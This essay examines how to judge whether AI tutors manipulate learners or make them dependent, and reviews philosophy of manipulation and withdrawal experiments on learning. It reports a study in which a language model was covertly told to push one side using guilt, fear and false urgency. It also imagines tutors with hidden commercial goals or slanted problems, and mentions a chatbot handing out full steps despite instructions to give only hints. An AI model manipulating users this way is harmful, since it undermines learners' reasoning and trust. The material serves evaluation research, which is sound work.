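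Someone defending the independence test cannot easily deny that such helpful influence is manipulation, or that it is wrong. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into staying away. He may well be justified, but it would still have been better to help her without manipulation. Likewise, the tutor in the exam case could have given the real date and explained why practice spread over three weeks works better than one panicked evening. This would have been better even if it had not led the student to practise more.

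A subtler defence is that the lie reduced the learner's autonomy for an evening but increased it over the term. This explains why the lie seems both wrong and forgivable. But if the lie was wrong because of what happened that evening, testing the learner's independence at the end of term will not reveal that wrong.

Honest help that works is easy to classify, because the tutor gradually withdraws its help as the learner improves, and the learner could describe what it is doing and why. Gorin's story about the planned lie raises one difficulty. A company could have its tutor teach this well until spring purely so that parents will trust it when it recommends an expensive exam course their children do not need. Until then, the transcripts and test results would be identical to those of an honest tutor. If Gorin is right, the manipulation has already begun, and only the company's plans would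 reveal it. A school can probably accept this limit, because the recommendation will appear in a transcript if the tutor ever makes it.

The kind tutor resembles the mentor in Liu and colleagues' example. It tells the learner that she would learn more by trying first, but when she still asks for the solution, it shows her every step. By summer she cannot start a problem without the tutor. The tutor hides nothing, says nothing false and puts no pressure on her.

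On Klenk's account, the kind tutor is not manipulative, even though somebody was careless about where its help would lead. He distinguishes carelessness about the method from carelessness about the outcome, and only the first makes an influence manipulative. In his example, a marketer whose poster states the real benefits of a medicine can avoid manipulation without caring about the ends of everyone who walks past. A tutor that explains each step likewise reveals reasons, however little thought its designers gave to the summer. Klenk would have a stronger objection if the tutor gave bare answers because they kept users coming back. The kind tutor is still a poor teacher, and a school has good grounds to replace it for that reason alone.

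A different problem arises when a tutor teaches algebra well but slants its learners' other views, because an examiner who tests only algebra would rate the tutor as excellent. Suppose its pupils score three points higher out of 20 than similar pupils who used worksheets, but its word problems about tax always take their figures from one party's leaflets, and the sensible character in its budgeting problems always banks with the sponsor. Every figure may be accurate, but the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that even purely factual information can manipulate through the choice of facts. Noggle's ideal for belief also covers what a person attends to as well as what is true. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's account applies too, because a pupil who is solving for *x* is unlikely to be thinking about who chose the numbers.

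Disclosing the sponsor would help, but it might not be enough. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, discusses the 1964 "Daisy" advertisement, which showed a small child counting flowers just before a nuclear explosion and insinuated that Barry Goldwater was likely to start a war. People often treat it as a model case of political manipulation, yet Noggle finds it difficult to see anything deceptive about its appeal to fear. This is his objection to Robert Goodin's definition of manipulation as power exercised deceptively and against a person's "putative will", meaning roughly what she would have done otherwise. The definition also suits schools poorly, because a fourteen-year-old who has never thought about tax may have no will on the subject to act against. The tutor's influence could then fail to count as manipulation exactly when its learners are easiest to influence.

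The independence test therefore fails as a definition of manipulation. A school that used it as one would wrongly accuse the kind tutor of manipulation and clear the tutors that lied about the exam and slanted the algebra problems.

### Three ways to repair the test

The algebra case is a reason to measure more abilities. The test should already cover whether learners can judge a tutor's claims about fractions. An examiner could also test whether they can judge the tutor's influence on them. For example, the examiner could show pupils a slanted tax problem and ask what it leaves out, or see whether they check a surprising exam date against the school calendar. Pupils who had spent a year with the slanted tutor might do worse at this than similar pupils who had not. If so, the wider test would detect a tutor that had passed the narrow one.

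But a learner can judge an influence correctly and still give in to it. She may know that the tutor is trying to make her feel guilty, resent it, and do the forty problems anyway. Widening the test also creates an odd incentive. If learners repeatedly caught a tutor lying, they would become suspicious and score better at judging tutors. The change also doesn't help the kind tutor, because its learners still cannot start a problem alone.

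The widened test can also become circular. If the examiner keeps adding abilities until they amount to the ability to resist manipulation, she needs to know what manipulation is before she can write the questions. Klenk makes a similar complaint about trickery accounts. A defender of trickery might say that voters who accept good arguments from an insincere politician break a norm against acting on disingenuous influence. Manipulation would then be roughly an attempt to make someone break a norm against being manipulated, which explains very little.

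A more modest repair would treat lost independence as evidence of manipulation. Klenk's view that manipulation often reduces autonomy supports this. So does the Stanford Encyclopedia's suggestion that undermining a person's confidence in herself may leave her more vulnerable to further manipulation. The evidence is weaker the more often honest tutors produce the same loss.

As an invented example, suppose that 20 out of 100 tutors manipulate their learners, and that 12 of those 20 reduce independence, as do 24 of the 80 honest ones. If a school finds that its tutor reduces independence, the probability that the tutor is manipulative rises from 20% to 12 in 36, or about 33%. If the school finds no loss, the probability falls to 8 in 64, or 12.5%. Either result should change the school's opinion somewhat but would leave it far from certain whether the tutor is manipulative.

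Nobody knows the real figures, which could be better or worse than these. There is some reason to expect only weak evidence of manipulation, because too much help is a common way for a tutor to make people reliant. With this repair, a bad result can therefore justify a closer look at a tutor but can no longer establish that it manipulates, and a good result does not clear it. An examiner must also allow for reasonable reliance, like a patient's on her doctor.

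The remaining repair adds a separate condition on the means of influence. The school checks transcripts for the tutor's use of false statements, guilt, unfounded attacks on the learner's confidence or undisclosed advertising, whatever the learners' results are. This sorts all the cases correctly except Gorin's patient liar, but it loses much of the independence test's appeal. The school could run that test by closing the tutor and setting a problem, without anybody having to agree about manipulation. To apply a condition on means, the school must read conversations and take a position on disputed questions, such as which emotional appeals go too far. It cannot simply ban emotional appeals, because graphic warnings about smoking are not obviously manipulative, even when they tell smokers nothing new.

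The school doesn't need a complete theory for this. Barnhill has suggested that, for many practical purposes, people can identify the feature of an influence that prompted the complaint, then ask whether that sort of influence is a problem. A parent who objects to a false deadline can explain what is wrong with it without choosing between Noggle's and Renzo's accounts.

AI tutors are also easier to check against Klenk's standard than human teachers. The standard depends on what the influencer would have done in different circumstances, which is hard to establish about a person. With a language model, an examiner can run the same conversation again with one fact changed. If the tutor calls the exam just as urgent when it is a month away as when it is on Friday, the date had little to do with the message. The examiner would need to run each version several times, because a model's replies vary.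 The results would show whether the tutor's urgency depends on the learner's actual reasons, but not why the company trained it to behave this way.

A school's best choice is to judge manipulation by the methods the tutor uses, and to treat lost independence as a reason to investigate. If what pupils can do alone falls unexpectedly, someone should read the transcripts. If the tutor has only given patient explanations, the problem is reliance, and the remedy is less help. But giving fewer hints would not stop the manipulation if the tutor has been telling pupils they cannot cope without it.

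Combining the two also makes sense because they apply to different lengths of time. A charge of manipulation usually concerns a single act, such as telling a learner that the exam is on Friday. That sentence has no measurable effect on her algebra, and D averages it with thousands of other messages from the term. The independence test is better at judging a relationship. No single offer to check an answer is objectionable, but a tutor that offers this after every line for a year may leave a learner unable to decide for herself whether she is right. Patricia Greenspan argues that manipulation, when it is wrong, violates the terms of the relationship between the two people. The terms of teaching plausibly include trying to make the teacher less necessary. On her view, a long record of growing reliance is relevant to a charge against a tutor, though it would not be for a salesman, but someone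 still has to show that the tutor manipulated its learners.

### An evaluation of the process

Researchers at Google DeepMind have tried to measure manipulative conduct directly. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine studies on the company's Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. They define manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason. By this definition, manipulation always causes "process harm", because it fails to respect the person's right to deliberate. It causes "outcome harm" only if it changes the person's beliefs or behaviour to their detriment. The researchers measured the two harms separately.

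The conversations were about public policy, investments or health supplements. Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, such as how strongly they supported a policy or how they would divide money between a safe fund and a risky one. About a third then read cards that favoured one side. The others had at least five exchanges with the model, which the researchers had secretly told to argue for one side. In half of these conversations, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative tactics. In the rest, they didn't tell it to manipulate, and they told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant. Everyone then gave a final opinion and had a chance to act on it, for example by signing a petition or staking bonus money on the chosen investments.

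To measure process harm, the researchers had a second language model check the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt and fear, false urgency, false promises, and making people doubt their own perception. When the researchers told the first model to manipulate, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one of the tactics. When they told it to persuade without deception, 8.8% still did, including some that appealed to guilt and fear.

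The model changed minds most easily about investments. Among participants who already leaned towards the fund that the model favoured, or had no preference, 17% of those who read cards moved at least halfway from their starting position to complete agreement. The figure was 42% for those who talked to the model without manipulative instructions and 49% with them. The share of participants willing to stake their bonus was also higher with the model, at 60% without manipulative instructions and 62% with them, against 52% with the cards. The model did much worse on health. Without manipulative instructions, it was less effective than the cards at strengthening an existing preference (50% against 58%).

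More manipulation did not reliably produce more influence. In the policy conversations, the explicit instructions more than tripled the rate of manipulative replies but made no significant difference to how many people changed their minds or acted. Appeals to guilt and fear were correlated with less change of opinion, while attacks on an opposing group and doubts about other sources of information were correlated with more. Akbulut and colleagues did not correct for the number of correlations they calculated, and the direction of cause is uncertain. The model may have appealed to guilt mainly with people who were already resisting. Still, the results support measuring conduct and outcomes separately, as do the cases of the false deadline and the kind tutor.

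This kind of evaluation would catch much of what the independence test misses in an AI tutor. False urgency and guilt are on the list of tactics, so the researchers' method could flag a false deadline no matter how much algebra the learner went on to practise. It could also flag a failed attempt to undermine her confidence, which would not show in her test results. The slanted algebra tutor closely resembles the condition in which the model had a hidden goal and was told not to deceive. Careful selection of true figures might not match any of the eight tactics, but asking pupils for their opinions before and after would show whether those opinions had changed.

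Reading for tactics is less objective than the percentages make it look. The model used for the reading agreed with experts on about 95% of clear examples, but with ordinary readers on only 57% of difficult ones. Experts who looked at a small sample of the difficult examples agreed with the model more than with the ordinary readers, but even that agreement was slight. Schools are likely to see disputes about whether "you really don't want to fall behind" is a guilt trip or a fair warning. The opinion measures have a different weakness, which is that they count any change of opinion, even one produced by a good argument.

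The evaluation also does not show whether a kind tutor leaves learners dependent on it. Akbulut and colleagues studied single conversations, did not include teaching, and did not test what participants could work out for themselves afterwards. A tutor that patiently solved every problem would use none of the eight tactics and would not change its learners' opinions about tax. To find out how it had affected their algebra, someone would have to test them without the tutor.

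## Designing an experiment that takes the tutor away

In a withdrawal experiment, researchers give some learners a tutor, take it away, and then compare their performance with that of similar learners who never had it. This provides both averages needed to calculate D. It also takes much more work than looking up the scores the tutor has already recorded, so many schools will be tempted to use those instead.

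### Why practice scores mislead

Psychologists had reasons to distrust practice scores long before there were AI tutors. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) reviews decades of experiments on the difference between the two. It defines performance as what an observer can measure during practice or straight after it, and learning as relatively permanent changes that support later recall and transfer. In one experiment, people practised following a target with a joystick, some while another person physically guided their movements. The guided group did better during training and on the first tests. Six weeks later the unguided group did better, and the guided group had retained no more than people who had only watched.

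The same reversal can occur in mathematics. Students learned to calculate the volumes of four shapes, either finishing all the problems on one shape before starting the next or working through the shapes in mixed order. Those who took one shape at a time solved more problems during practice but fewer a week later, probably because a student on her third problem about the same shape already knows which formula to use and doesn't practise choosing one.

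Both experiments show that practice scores can rise while learning falls, but neither shows that AI tutors do harm, and guiding a learner's hand is not much like giving a hint. Schools also can't safely rely on learners to judge how well they are learning. In a survey that Soderstrom and Bjork cite, 93% of students thought that cramming study into one block was more effective than spreading it out, although hundreds of experiments have found the opposite.

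### The drop on removal and the effect of the tutor

A school that tests its pupils without the tutor can still make the wrong comparison. In this invented example, three similar groups take the same test, marked out of 100.

| | Score with tutor | Score without tutor | Drop on removal | Difference from untutored learners (D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tutor | – | 70 | – | – |
| Tutor A | 80 | 66 | 14 | −4 |
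| Tutor B | 95 | 78 | 17 | +8 |

Tutor B passes the independence test and tutor A fails it, because the test depends on D, not on how far scores drop when the tutor is removed. Tutor B's learners drop further, 17 points against 14, and could accurately be called more dependent on their tutor. But they end up 8 points ahead of learners who had no tutor, while tutor A's learners end up 4 points behind.

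The drop mostly reflects how much help the tutor was giving at the time, so a company could reduce it by making the tutor worse. If B's hints got worse until its learners scored 85 with the tutor and 72 without, the drop would shrink to 13, the smallest of all, even though the learners' unassisted score would have fallen by 6 points.

Outside an experiment, even a drop in scores when students lose access to AI is hard to interpret. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reanalysed records from 181 university students and found that they scored much higher on assignments, where they could use AI, than on supervised exams, where they could not. But the exams also differed from the assignments in format, timing and stakes, so Fan could not attribute the gap to AI.

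### Setting up the groups

The experiment begins with everyone taking a pretest without a tutor. The pretest lets the examiner calculate D separately for learners who were already struggling. She can also use it to exclude people who lack the basic skills, which is fair as long as she does so before anyone has used the tutor. If one group loses many more people than the other, something has probably gone wrong. If nearly everyone gets full marks, the pretest can't separate strong learners from average ones. The examiner could do without a pretest, since random assignment makes large groups similar on average, and a pretest takes time and gives both groups some extra practice.

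The tutor should then be assigned at random. If pupils volunteer, the keen ones may sign up first, and D will partly measure their keenness. Assigning individual pupils gives the most precise result, but classmates may share the tutor. Assigning whole classes prevents most sharing but requires many more pupils, because classmates have the same teacher and tend to resemble one another. The groups need not be equal in size. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026), a trial with university students learning Python or game theory, assigned two students to AI for every one in the control group, because the researchers also wanted to study differences in how people used it. Very unequal pretest averages suggest that the assignment failed or that the groups were too small.

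The groups have to be larger than most schools would expect. If scores in the invented example have a standard deviation of 20 points, the examiner would need roughly 400 learners in each group for a four-in-five chance of detecting tutor A's 4-point loss. Fan recommends planning for effects of that size or half that size, with samples in the thousands once researchers account for the clustering of students in courses. Most schools would have to join a larger trial or rely on someone else's.

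During practice, the examiner can give both groups the same number of problems or the same amount of time. People with an assistant that gives answers may work quickly, so they can end up spending less time thinking if the number is fixed, or covering more problems if the time is fixed. A school that sets homework by the exercise should fix the number, and one replacing a lesson should fix the time. The control group also needs the feedback it would normally get. If its members never find out which answers were wrong, the tutored group may do better merely because the tutor marks the work.

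Some learners will ignore a tutor they have been given, and some in the control group will find one elsewhere. Either makes the groups more alike and usually hides part of the effect. The examiner should still count everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, because moving those who ignored the tutor would undo the random assignment. D then measures the effect of offering the tutor. Fan distinguishes the kind of help a system is set to provide from the share of the thinking that learners actually do, and the experiment randomises only the kind of help.

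### Removing the tutor and testing

The examiner can announce that the tutor will be removed or make it a surprise. Learners who expect a test without help may practise differently, but this is realistic in a school, where pupils know they will sit exams alone. Without an announcement, practice is closer to ordinary use, but the first unassisted problem may come as a shock. The control group should lose something at the same moment, such as a sheet of worked examples, so that both groups experience a change. If shock is lowering the scores, the tutored learners should do worst on the first few problems and then catch up, a pattern that only a fairly long test would reveal.

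Both groups then take the same unassisted test, preferably marked by someone who does not know who had the tutor. Letting them take it at home is cheaper than supervising them but makes cheating easy. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) used placement tests from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform, to compare word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require moving a plot on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem, relative to graph problems, fell by about 25% on supervised tests and rose by 85% on unsupervised ones. The researchers inferred AI use from this pattern rather than observing it, and the 25% estimate is uncertain. Still, an examiner who had only the unsupervised scores would have concluded that students were improving. In the Python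 and game theory trial, the researchers required screen recordings to check for unauthorised help.

An immediate test loses few participants, but a delayed one can reverse its result. In another experiment that Soderstrom and Bjork describe, some people studied a list of 40 words five times, while others studied it once and then tried four times to recall it. Those who had only studied did much better after five minutes but worse after a week. Pan and Bjork (2020) describe retention as lasting weeks, months or years, so the next morning is a very short delay for a test.

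Taking the first test is also practice for the second. The researchers in the word-list experiment avoided this by testing different people at five minutes and at one week, which requires more participants. An examiner with few learners may have to test the same ones twice. She should then compare the pretest scores of those who came back and those who did not, because D will look too good if the learners who relied most on the tutor stay away.

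The examiner has to judge how unfamiliar to make the problems on the transfer test, which might include the question about the jug. If they are too unfamiliar, both groups may average near zero, which would hide any effect of the tutor. Fan argues that measures of learning should be unassisted and delayed, and should include transfer. An experiment that omits the delay or the transfer problems can still be informative, but it measures a narrower ability.

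The last measurement is persistence, or whether learners keep trying when a problem is hard. The examiner can count skipped problems, time how long people work before giving up, or see who carries on when they are free to stop. Skips are the easiest to record but hard to interpret, since a learner may skip a problem because she is bored or because she correctly sees that she cannot solve it. Paying for correct answers makes the test a better measure of ability but may hide an unwillingness to try without pay. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, paid for performance after removing the AI and found no deficit, whereas Liu and colleagues did not tie pay to correct answers in their experiments. The tasks also differed, so the contrast does not show that pay made the difference.

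### Three experiments by Liu and colleagues

Liu and colleagues ran three withdrawal experiments with 1,222 adults in the United States, recruited online. In the first, 354 people worked on 15 fraction problems. The researchers randomly assigned 191 of them to have an answer-giving assistant for the first twelve problems, while the other 163 worked alone. Anyone who got a problem wrong saw the correct solution, so the control condition resembled a worksheet with an answer key. Nobody had help on the last three problems.

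Participants who had used the assistant solved an average of 57% of the last three problems, compared with 74% in the control group. They also skipped 20% of these problems, compared with 11% in the control group. D is therefore −17 percentage points, a large loss for a session of about 13 minutes.

But the researchers had made a mistake in deciding whom to exclude. They removed people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, intending to keep only those who could do basic fractions. Someone in the AI group who could not do fractions could still pass by copying answers. The rule therefore removed 6 of the 191 people in the AI group but 43 of the 163 in the control group. The people left in the control group were probably better at fractions from the start than those left in the AI group.

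If none of the 49 excluded people would have solved any of the last three problems, a rough calculation shows that including them would bring the AI group's average to about 55% and the control group's to about 54%, eliminating the difference. This is the extreme case, since some of them could presumably have solved a problem or two, but it means the first experiment alone cannot establish a loss. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the exclusions may have inflated the gap.

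The researchers corrected this in the second experiment, which had 667 participants. Everyone first took a pretest of three easy fraction problems without help. Those who failed an attention check or solved none of the problems were excluded, which removed 11.7% of the AI group and 12.9% of the control group. The control group also had a sidebar during practice that showed solutions to the pretest problems, which both groups had already seen. They lost the sidebar when the AI group lost the assistant.

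With these repairs, the gap shrank to 6 points. The AI group solved 71% of the final problems and the control group 77%. The difference was statistically significant, but the loss could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 12 points. The AI group skipped 10% of the problems and the control group 7%, a difference that was not significant. Among people who had solved all three pretest problems, the gap was about the same, with the AI group solving 78% and the control group 85%.

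The third experiment tested reading comprehension in 201 participants. They answered one pretest question, five practice questions with or without the assistant, and three final questions alone. The control group had general reading tips in a sidebar until the final questions. After exclusions, 85 people remained in the AI group and 83 in the control group. The AI group answered 76% of the final questions correctly and skipped 8%, while the control group answered 89% correctly and skipped 1%. Here the researchers also counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, because nobody could have read the texts in that time. One pretest question is a weak measure of reading ability, but the groups lost similar shares of people, and the result held when the researchers dropped the two lowest scorers from the AI group.

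Together, the three experiments are good evidence that this assistant left people less able to do the next few problems than practising alone would have. They provide weaker evidence about persistence. Liu and colleagues scored a skipped problem as wrong, so giving up more often lowers the solve rate. But even if everyone would have solved the extra problems they skipped, the extra skipping could explain only about half of the gap in solve rates in each experiment, and the rest comes from wrong answers.

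The fraction tests also did not measure transfer. One of the three final problems had already appeared during practice, and the other two used the same operations on different numbers. A control participant who had worked through the repeated problem could remember more of it than someone who had pasted in the assistant's answer. That is a real effect of the assistant, but it concerns practised problems. It is also not evidence of manipulation, because the assistant gave people help they had asked for.

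### Direct answers and hints

At the end of the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used the assistant. The results seem useful for anyone designing a guided tutor.

| | People | Solved on final test | Skipped on final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly direct answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| Hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Did not use it | 37 | 89% | 7% |
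| Control group | 277 | 77% | 7% |

These results don't show that asking for hints protects people or that asking for answers harms them, because chance decided only who had the assistant. Participants chose what to ask it, and people who ask for hints may already be more interested in fractions, or more confident, than people who ask for answers. Liu and colleagues say that the comparison between these groups is not necessarily causal. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) makes the same distinction about another trial, by Shen and Tamkin, in which chance decided who had AI but not how they used it.

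People who had access to the assistant but did not use it solved 89% of the final problems, 12 percentage points more than the control group. The assistant is very unlikely to have taught them fractions, since they didn't use it. They were probably unusually able or determined already. The control group must contain similar people, but its average also includes people who would have asked the assistant for every answer if they had been given the chance.

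Liu and colleagues found no significant differences between these groups on the pretest, which is somewhat reassuring, but its three easy problems measure skill only coarsely and motivation even more so. After the final test, participants described how they had used the assistant, so a bad result could have affected what they remembered or admitted. To find out whether hints help, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to a tutor that gives only hints.

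Even if the figure for hint users did measure the effect of hints, it would not meet the "more able" standard for a tutor. Hint users solved 76% of the final problems after working through eleven problems with an assistant, while the control group, which had an answer key, solved 77%. These averages would meet the "no less able" standard for a tool if the examiner tolerates a loss of a point or two. But with only 82 hint users, the results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 9 points to a gain of about 7, so even this weaker standard is unproven.

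### What fifteen minutes cannot show

The sessions lasted about 15 minutes and the final test came immediately afterwards, so these experiments don't show whether the loss would have lasted until the next day, or whether it would grow or shrink over a term of daily use. Someone who did badly without the assistant one day might ask it for fewer answers the next, or for more because she had found working without it unpleasant.

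Liu and colleagues expect the losses from AI help to compound. They suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels harder and they ask for help sooner. People who seldom work alone may also never find out what they can do. Both ideas are plausible, but a simpler explanation also fits the results. The control group had just solved a dozen fraction problems, while many in the AI group had mainly copied answers, so those people had less practice when the test began.

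If that explanation is right, the assistant may not have taken away any ability people already had. Those who asked for direct answers scored 11 points lower on the final test than on their pretest, but the pretest had only one-step problems, and two of the three final problems were longer. Learners with a negative D may still be as able as before, which a parent would probably want to know.

Surprise at losing the assistant is another possible explanation. The instructions told the AI group that ChatGPT would be unavailable for some problems, but it then disappeared without warning. In the second and third experiments, the control group's sidebar disappeared too, so everyone saw a similar change on the screen. The AI group still lost more, because an assistant that can answer the next question is much more useful than solutions people have already seen.

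The hint users' results are some evidence against surprise as the explanation. They lost the same assistant at the same moment, yet skipped slightly fewer problems than the control group. However, they had chosen to rely on it less, so they lost less help when it was removed. Researchers could test this better by telling people exactly when they would lose the assistant, giving both groups a few unscored problems before the test, and testing them again the next day, when any surprise should have worn off.

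The remaining doubt is whether everyone worked alone. Liu and colleagues asked participants not to use AI during the final test, and asked the control group not to use it at all, but the participants were online and could have opened another chatbot. They had little reason to, since their pay did not depend on correct answers. The researchers also required answers as fractions to discourage the use of calculators. The true loss is larger than reported if some of the AI group kept using AI during the final test, and smaller if the cheating on that test was mostly in the control group. Supervision would remove most of this uncertainty, and a school can arrange it more easily than online researchers can, because its pupils are already in the room.

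## What learners could do after AI help was removed

Researchers have taken AI help away from schoolchildren, university students and working programmers, sometimes after weeks of use. Some studies found that learners ended up less able than a comparison group, some found them more able, and several could not detect a difference. Walker, Fesler and colleagues review this research for Stanford University's SCALE initiative. In their November 2026 update, they count 52 papers with strong causal evidence on AI in education, 42 of them about tools that students use. Much of this work has not yet been peer reviewed, and most of the newer studies took place in universities, so there is little evidence about primary school pupils.

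### Answers and hints in Turkish classrooms

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with about 1,000 high-school students in Türkiye that later researchers often cite. It compared two mathematics assistants, both built on GPT-4, with practice without AI. GPT Base gave answers and worked much like ChatGPT. GPT Tutor guided students and also drew on input from teachers. The students had four 90-minute sessions over a semester, and in each session they practised and then took an exam without AI.

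During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the control group, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. On the exam, the GPT Tutor group scored about the same as the control group, but the GPT Base group scored 17% lower. These percentages are relative to the control group's score. The first experiment by Liu and colleagues found a loss of 17 percentage points, which is a relative loss of 23%.

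GPT Tutor avoided the harm that GPT Base did, so it did well by the "no less able" standard. It did not meet the "more able" standard, as nothing in the exam results suggests that it made students more independent. Its D was close to zero. Although it more than doubled practice scores, its students did no better on the exam than classmates who had practised without AI. Shapiro and Lindemann (2026), in *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education*, warn readers not to mistake this for a learning gain.

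The researchers think the loss occurred because the GPT Base group depended on the software to solve the problems and did not learn the underlying concepts well enough for the exam, according to Knowledge at Wharton, which is published by the business school where some of them work. This is plausible, and it would also explain why hints did less damage. But GPT Tutor had the teachers' guidance as well as instructions to withhold answers, so having to think, better explanations, or both may have protected its students.

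### Guided tutors that did better than the alternative

Greg Kestin and colleagues tested a guided tutor against a harder comparison, active-learning classes in an undergraduate physics course at Harvard. Students in these classes spend much of the time working on and discussing problems. Each student learned one topic with the tutor and another in class, so the comparison did not depend on which students were stronger. According to Shapiro and Lindemann, students learned more with the tutor.

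Few products could claim a "more able" result like this one against good human teaching. But the researchers built the tutor with structured content and teaching guidance for those particular lessons, so the result is weak evidence about asking a general chatbot about physics. The gains were also immediate, and the teaching covered only a short stretch of the course. In the joystick experiment, guided practice looked better until people came back six weeks later, which is a reason to want a delayed test before replacing any classes.

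The Eedi trial also compared AI tutoring with human tutoring, and it measured how pupils did on later topics. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports on 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five UK schools, who used the company's mathematics platform over seven weeks. Pupils who needed help chatted either with a human tutor or with LearnLM, whose drafts a human tutor checked. After help from LearnLM, pupils succeeded on 66.2% of problems on those later topics, compared with 60.7% after help from human tutors alone.

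A gain on later topics is better evidence of independence than a gain on the same problem. However, the study compared human tutors working alone with human tutors using LearnLM. The tutors approved the vast majority of LearnLM's drafts without edits, which suggests that the model did most of the teaching, but they could still stop the worst ones. The result therefore doesn't show how well LearnLM would work in a school that used it without tutors.

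The design also makes the Eedi trial a poor test of reliance. The researchers recommend that future trials keep each pupil on one kind of support throughout and track progress over several months. Their own trial did not do this, so if LearnLM gradually made pupils reliant, some of the effect would have carried over into sessions with human tutors. The tutors may also have picked up ideas from LearnLM and used them when working alone, which would make LearnLM's advantage look smaller than it was. Pupils also kept access to the platform, since their schools used it for regular lessons.

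OpenAI's trial of study mode used a less demanding comparison, a control group that studied with resources such as Google Search and YouTube, with Google's AI overviews switched off. More than 300 college students prepared for neuroscience and microeconomics exams in nominally 40-minute study sessions. Students offered study mode scored about 15% higher than the control group in microeconomics. They scored slightly higher in neuroscience, but OpenAI could not distinguish that difference from chance.

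OpenAI notes that technical problems and trouble getting started reduced study time in neuroscience, which may explain the disappointing result there. It should look just as hard for incidental causes of the good result in microeconomics. OpenAI describes the analysis as early, and doesn't say how long after studying students took the exam or whether anything prevented them from using AI during it. Until it reports both, the microeconomics result is promising evidence that study mode taught people something, but weak evidence about what they could do alone.

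A trial by Kao and colleagues with 90 Taiwanese tenth-graders, summarised by Walker and colleagues, gives study mode some support. Students who used study mode scored higher on argumentation and critical thinking than both those who gave each other feedback and those who had neither. The groups did not differ significantly in their ability to plan and monitor their own studying, which arguably matters more for independence.

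The review also includes a much larger trial of a guided tutor, which Google's LearnLM team and the organisation Fab AI ran with 1,423 pupils in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, teachers used Gemini's Guided Learning in half of their mathematics lessons. Pupils worked in pairs towards their teacher's objectives, then discussed the work as a class. Their mathematics scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations compared with ordinary lessons, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The lessons also included the teachers' planning and the class discussions, so the gain cannot be attributed to the tutor alone.

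### Guided tutors that made no detectable difference

In a course on mathematical proofs at Carnegie Mellon University, researchers randomly gave 75 students access to the AI after the first midterm and 78 others access after the second. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* reports that early access raised homework scores by 2.56 points. It estimates that early access lowered second-midterm scores by 2.47 points, with a plausible range from a loss of 5.60 to a gain of 0.66. Because that range includes losses of more than two points, a department willing to accept a two-point loss could not conclude from this result that the AI was safe.

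The students had two tools. One gave feedback on a proof only after the student had submitted an attempt. The other was a chatbot instructed to give hints and avoid complete steps, but students could get those steps by pressing for them. In one exchange, a student wrote "I don't know, tell me", and the chatbot supplied the next step. When the student then asked for the answer, it supplied that step too and asked another question. The chatbot also made mistakes. In one conversation, it swapped two quantities in a formula and then encouraged the student to verify the result.

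Two features of the trial would have made any effect harder to detect. Sixteen of the 75 students with early access never used either tool. The course also allowed outside resources for homework, so students without access could have used ChatGPT instead.

Once everyone had access, students who sent the chatbot more messages tended to do worse on the third midterm, by about 3 points for every 100 messages. Requests for feedback on a submitted proof showed no such pattern. The researchers conclude that chatbots should not serve as tutors, but this goes further than their evidence. Students chose how much to use the chatbot and the feedback tool, and less confident students used both more. The researchers adjusted for confidence and earlier scores, but a student who fell behind shortly before the exam might have sent more messages and done worse even if the messages did no harm.

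A far larger trial in American schools also found little benefit. Oreopoulos and colleagues, whose results Walker and colleagues summarise, studied 6,997 pupils in grades 6 to 8 who practised on a mathematics platform with or without an AI tutor that gave hints and explanations. Pupils with the tutor worked more slowly, finished fewer questions and did no better overall on a delayed test. The tutor did help with one practised item when pupils had to get three questions right in a row before moving on.

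In a trial by Rotter and colleagues, 105 university students in Spain did three reading tasks with a chatbot they could use freely, with a chatbot that the system made available only at certain moments, or with no chatbot. Students with controlled access scored higher on a later test than those with free access, but not significantly higher than those with no chatbot. A company selling such a system could truthfully advertise that its students learn more than ordinary chatbot users, but a school whose pupils don't use chatbots would have little reason to buy it.

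### Assistants that could do the whole task

An experiment on programmers seems to offer the strongest evidence against giving learners full answers. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 people who already used Python to complete two tasks with Trio, a programming library new to them. Half could use an AI assistant that saw their code and could write a complete, correct solution. All participants had up to 35 minutes and were told to work as fast as possible. They then took a quiz without AI on the ideas behind Trio, reading code and finding errors.

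According to InfoQ (2026), the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%. The loss is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the control group's score, though Shen and Tamkin describe it as 17%. The study had so few people that the true loss could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 30 points, by a rough calculation from their figures. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that was not statistically significant.

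The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. People with the assistant learned less about Trio, but nobody lost a skill, since nobody in the trial knew Trio beforehand.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns. Those who kept asking the assistant to fix their errors averaged 24% on the quiz and took 31 minutes, the longest of any pattern. Those who had it write the code and then worked to understand that code averaged 86%. These averages could easily be luck, since only 26 people were spread over the six patterns, and participants chose their own way of working, so the patterns may not have caused the scores. Still, the people with the best scores had received complete solutions, which is some evidence against the view that a full answer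 always prevents learning.

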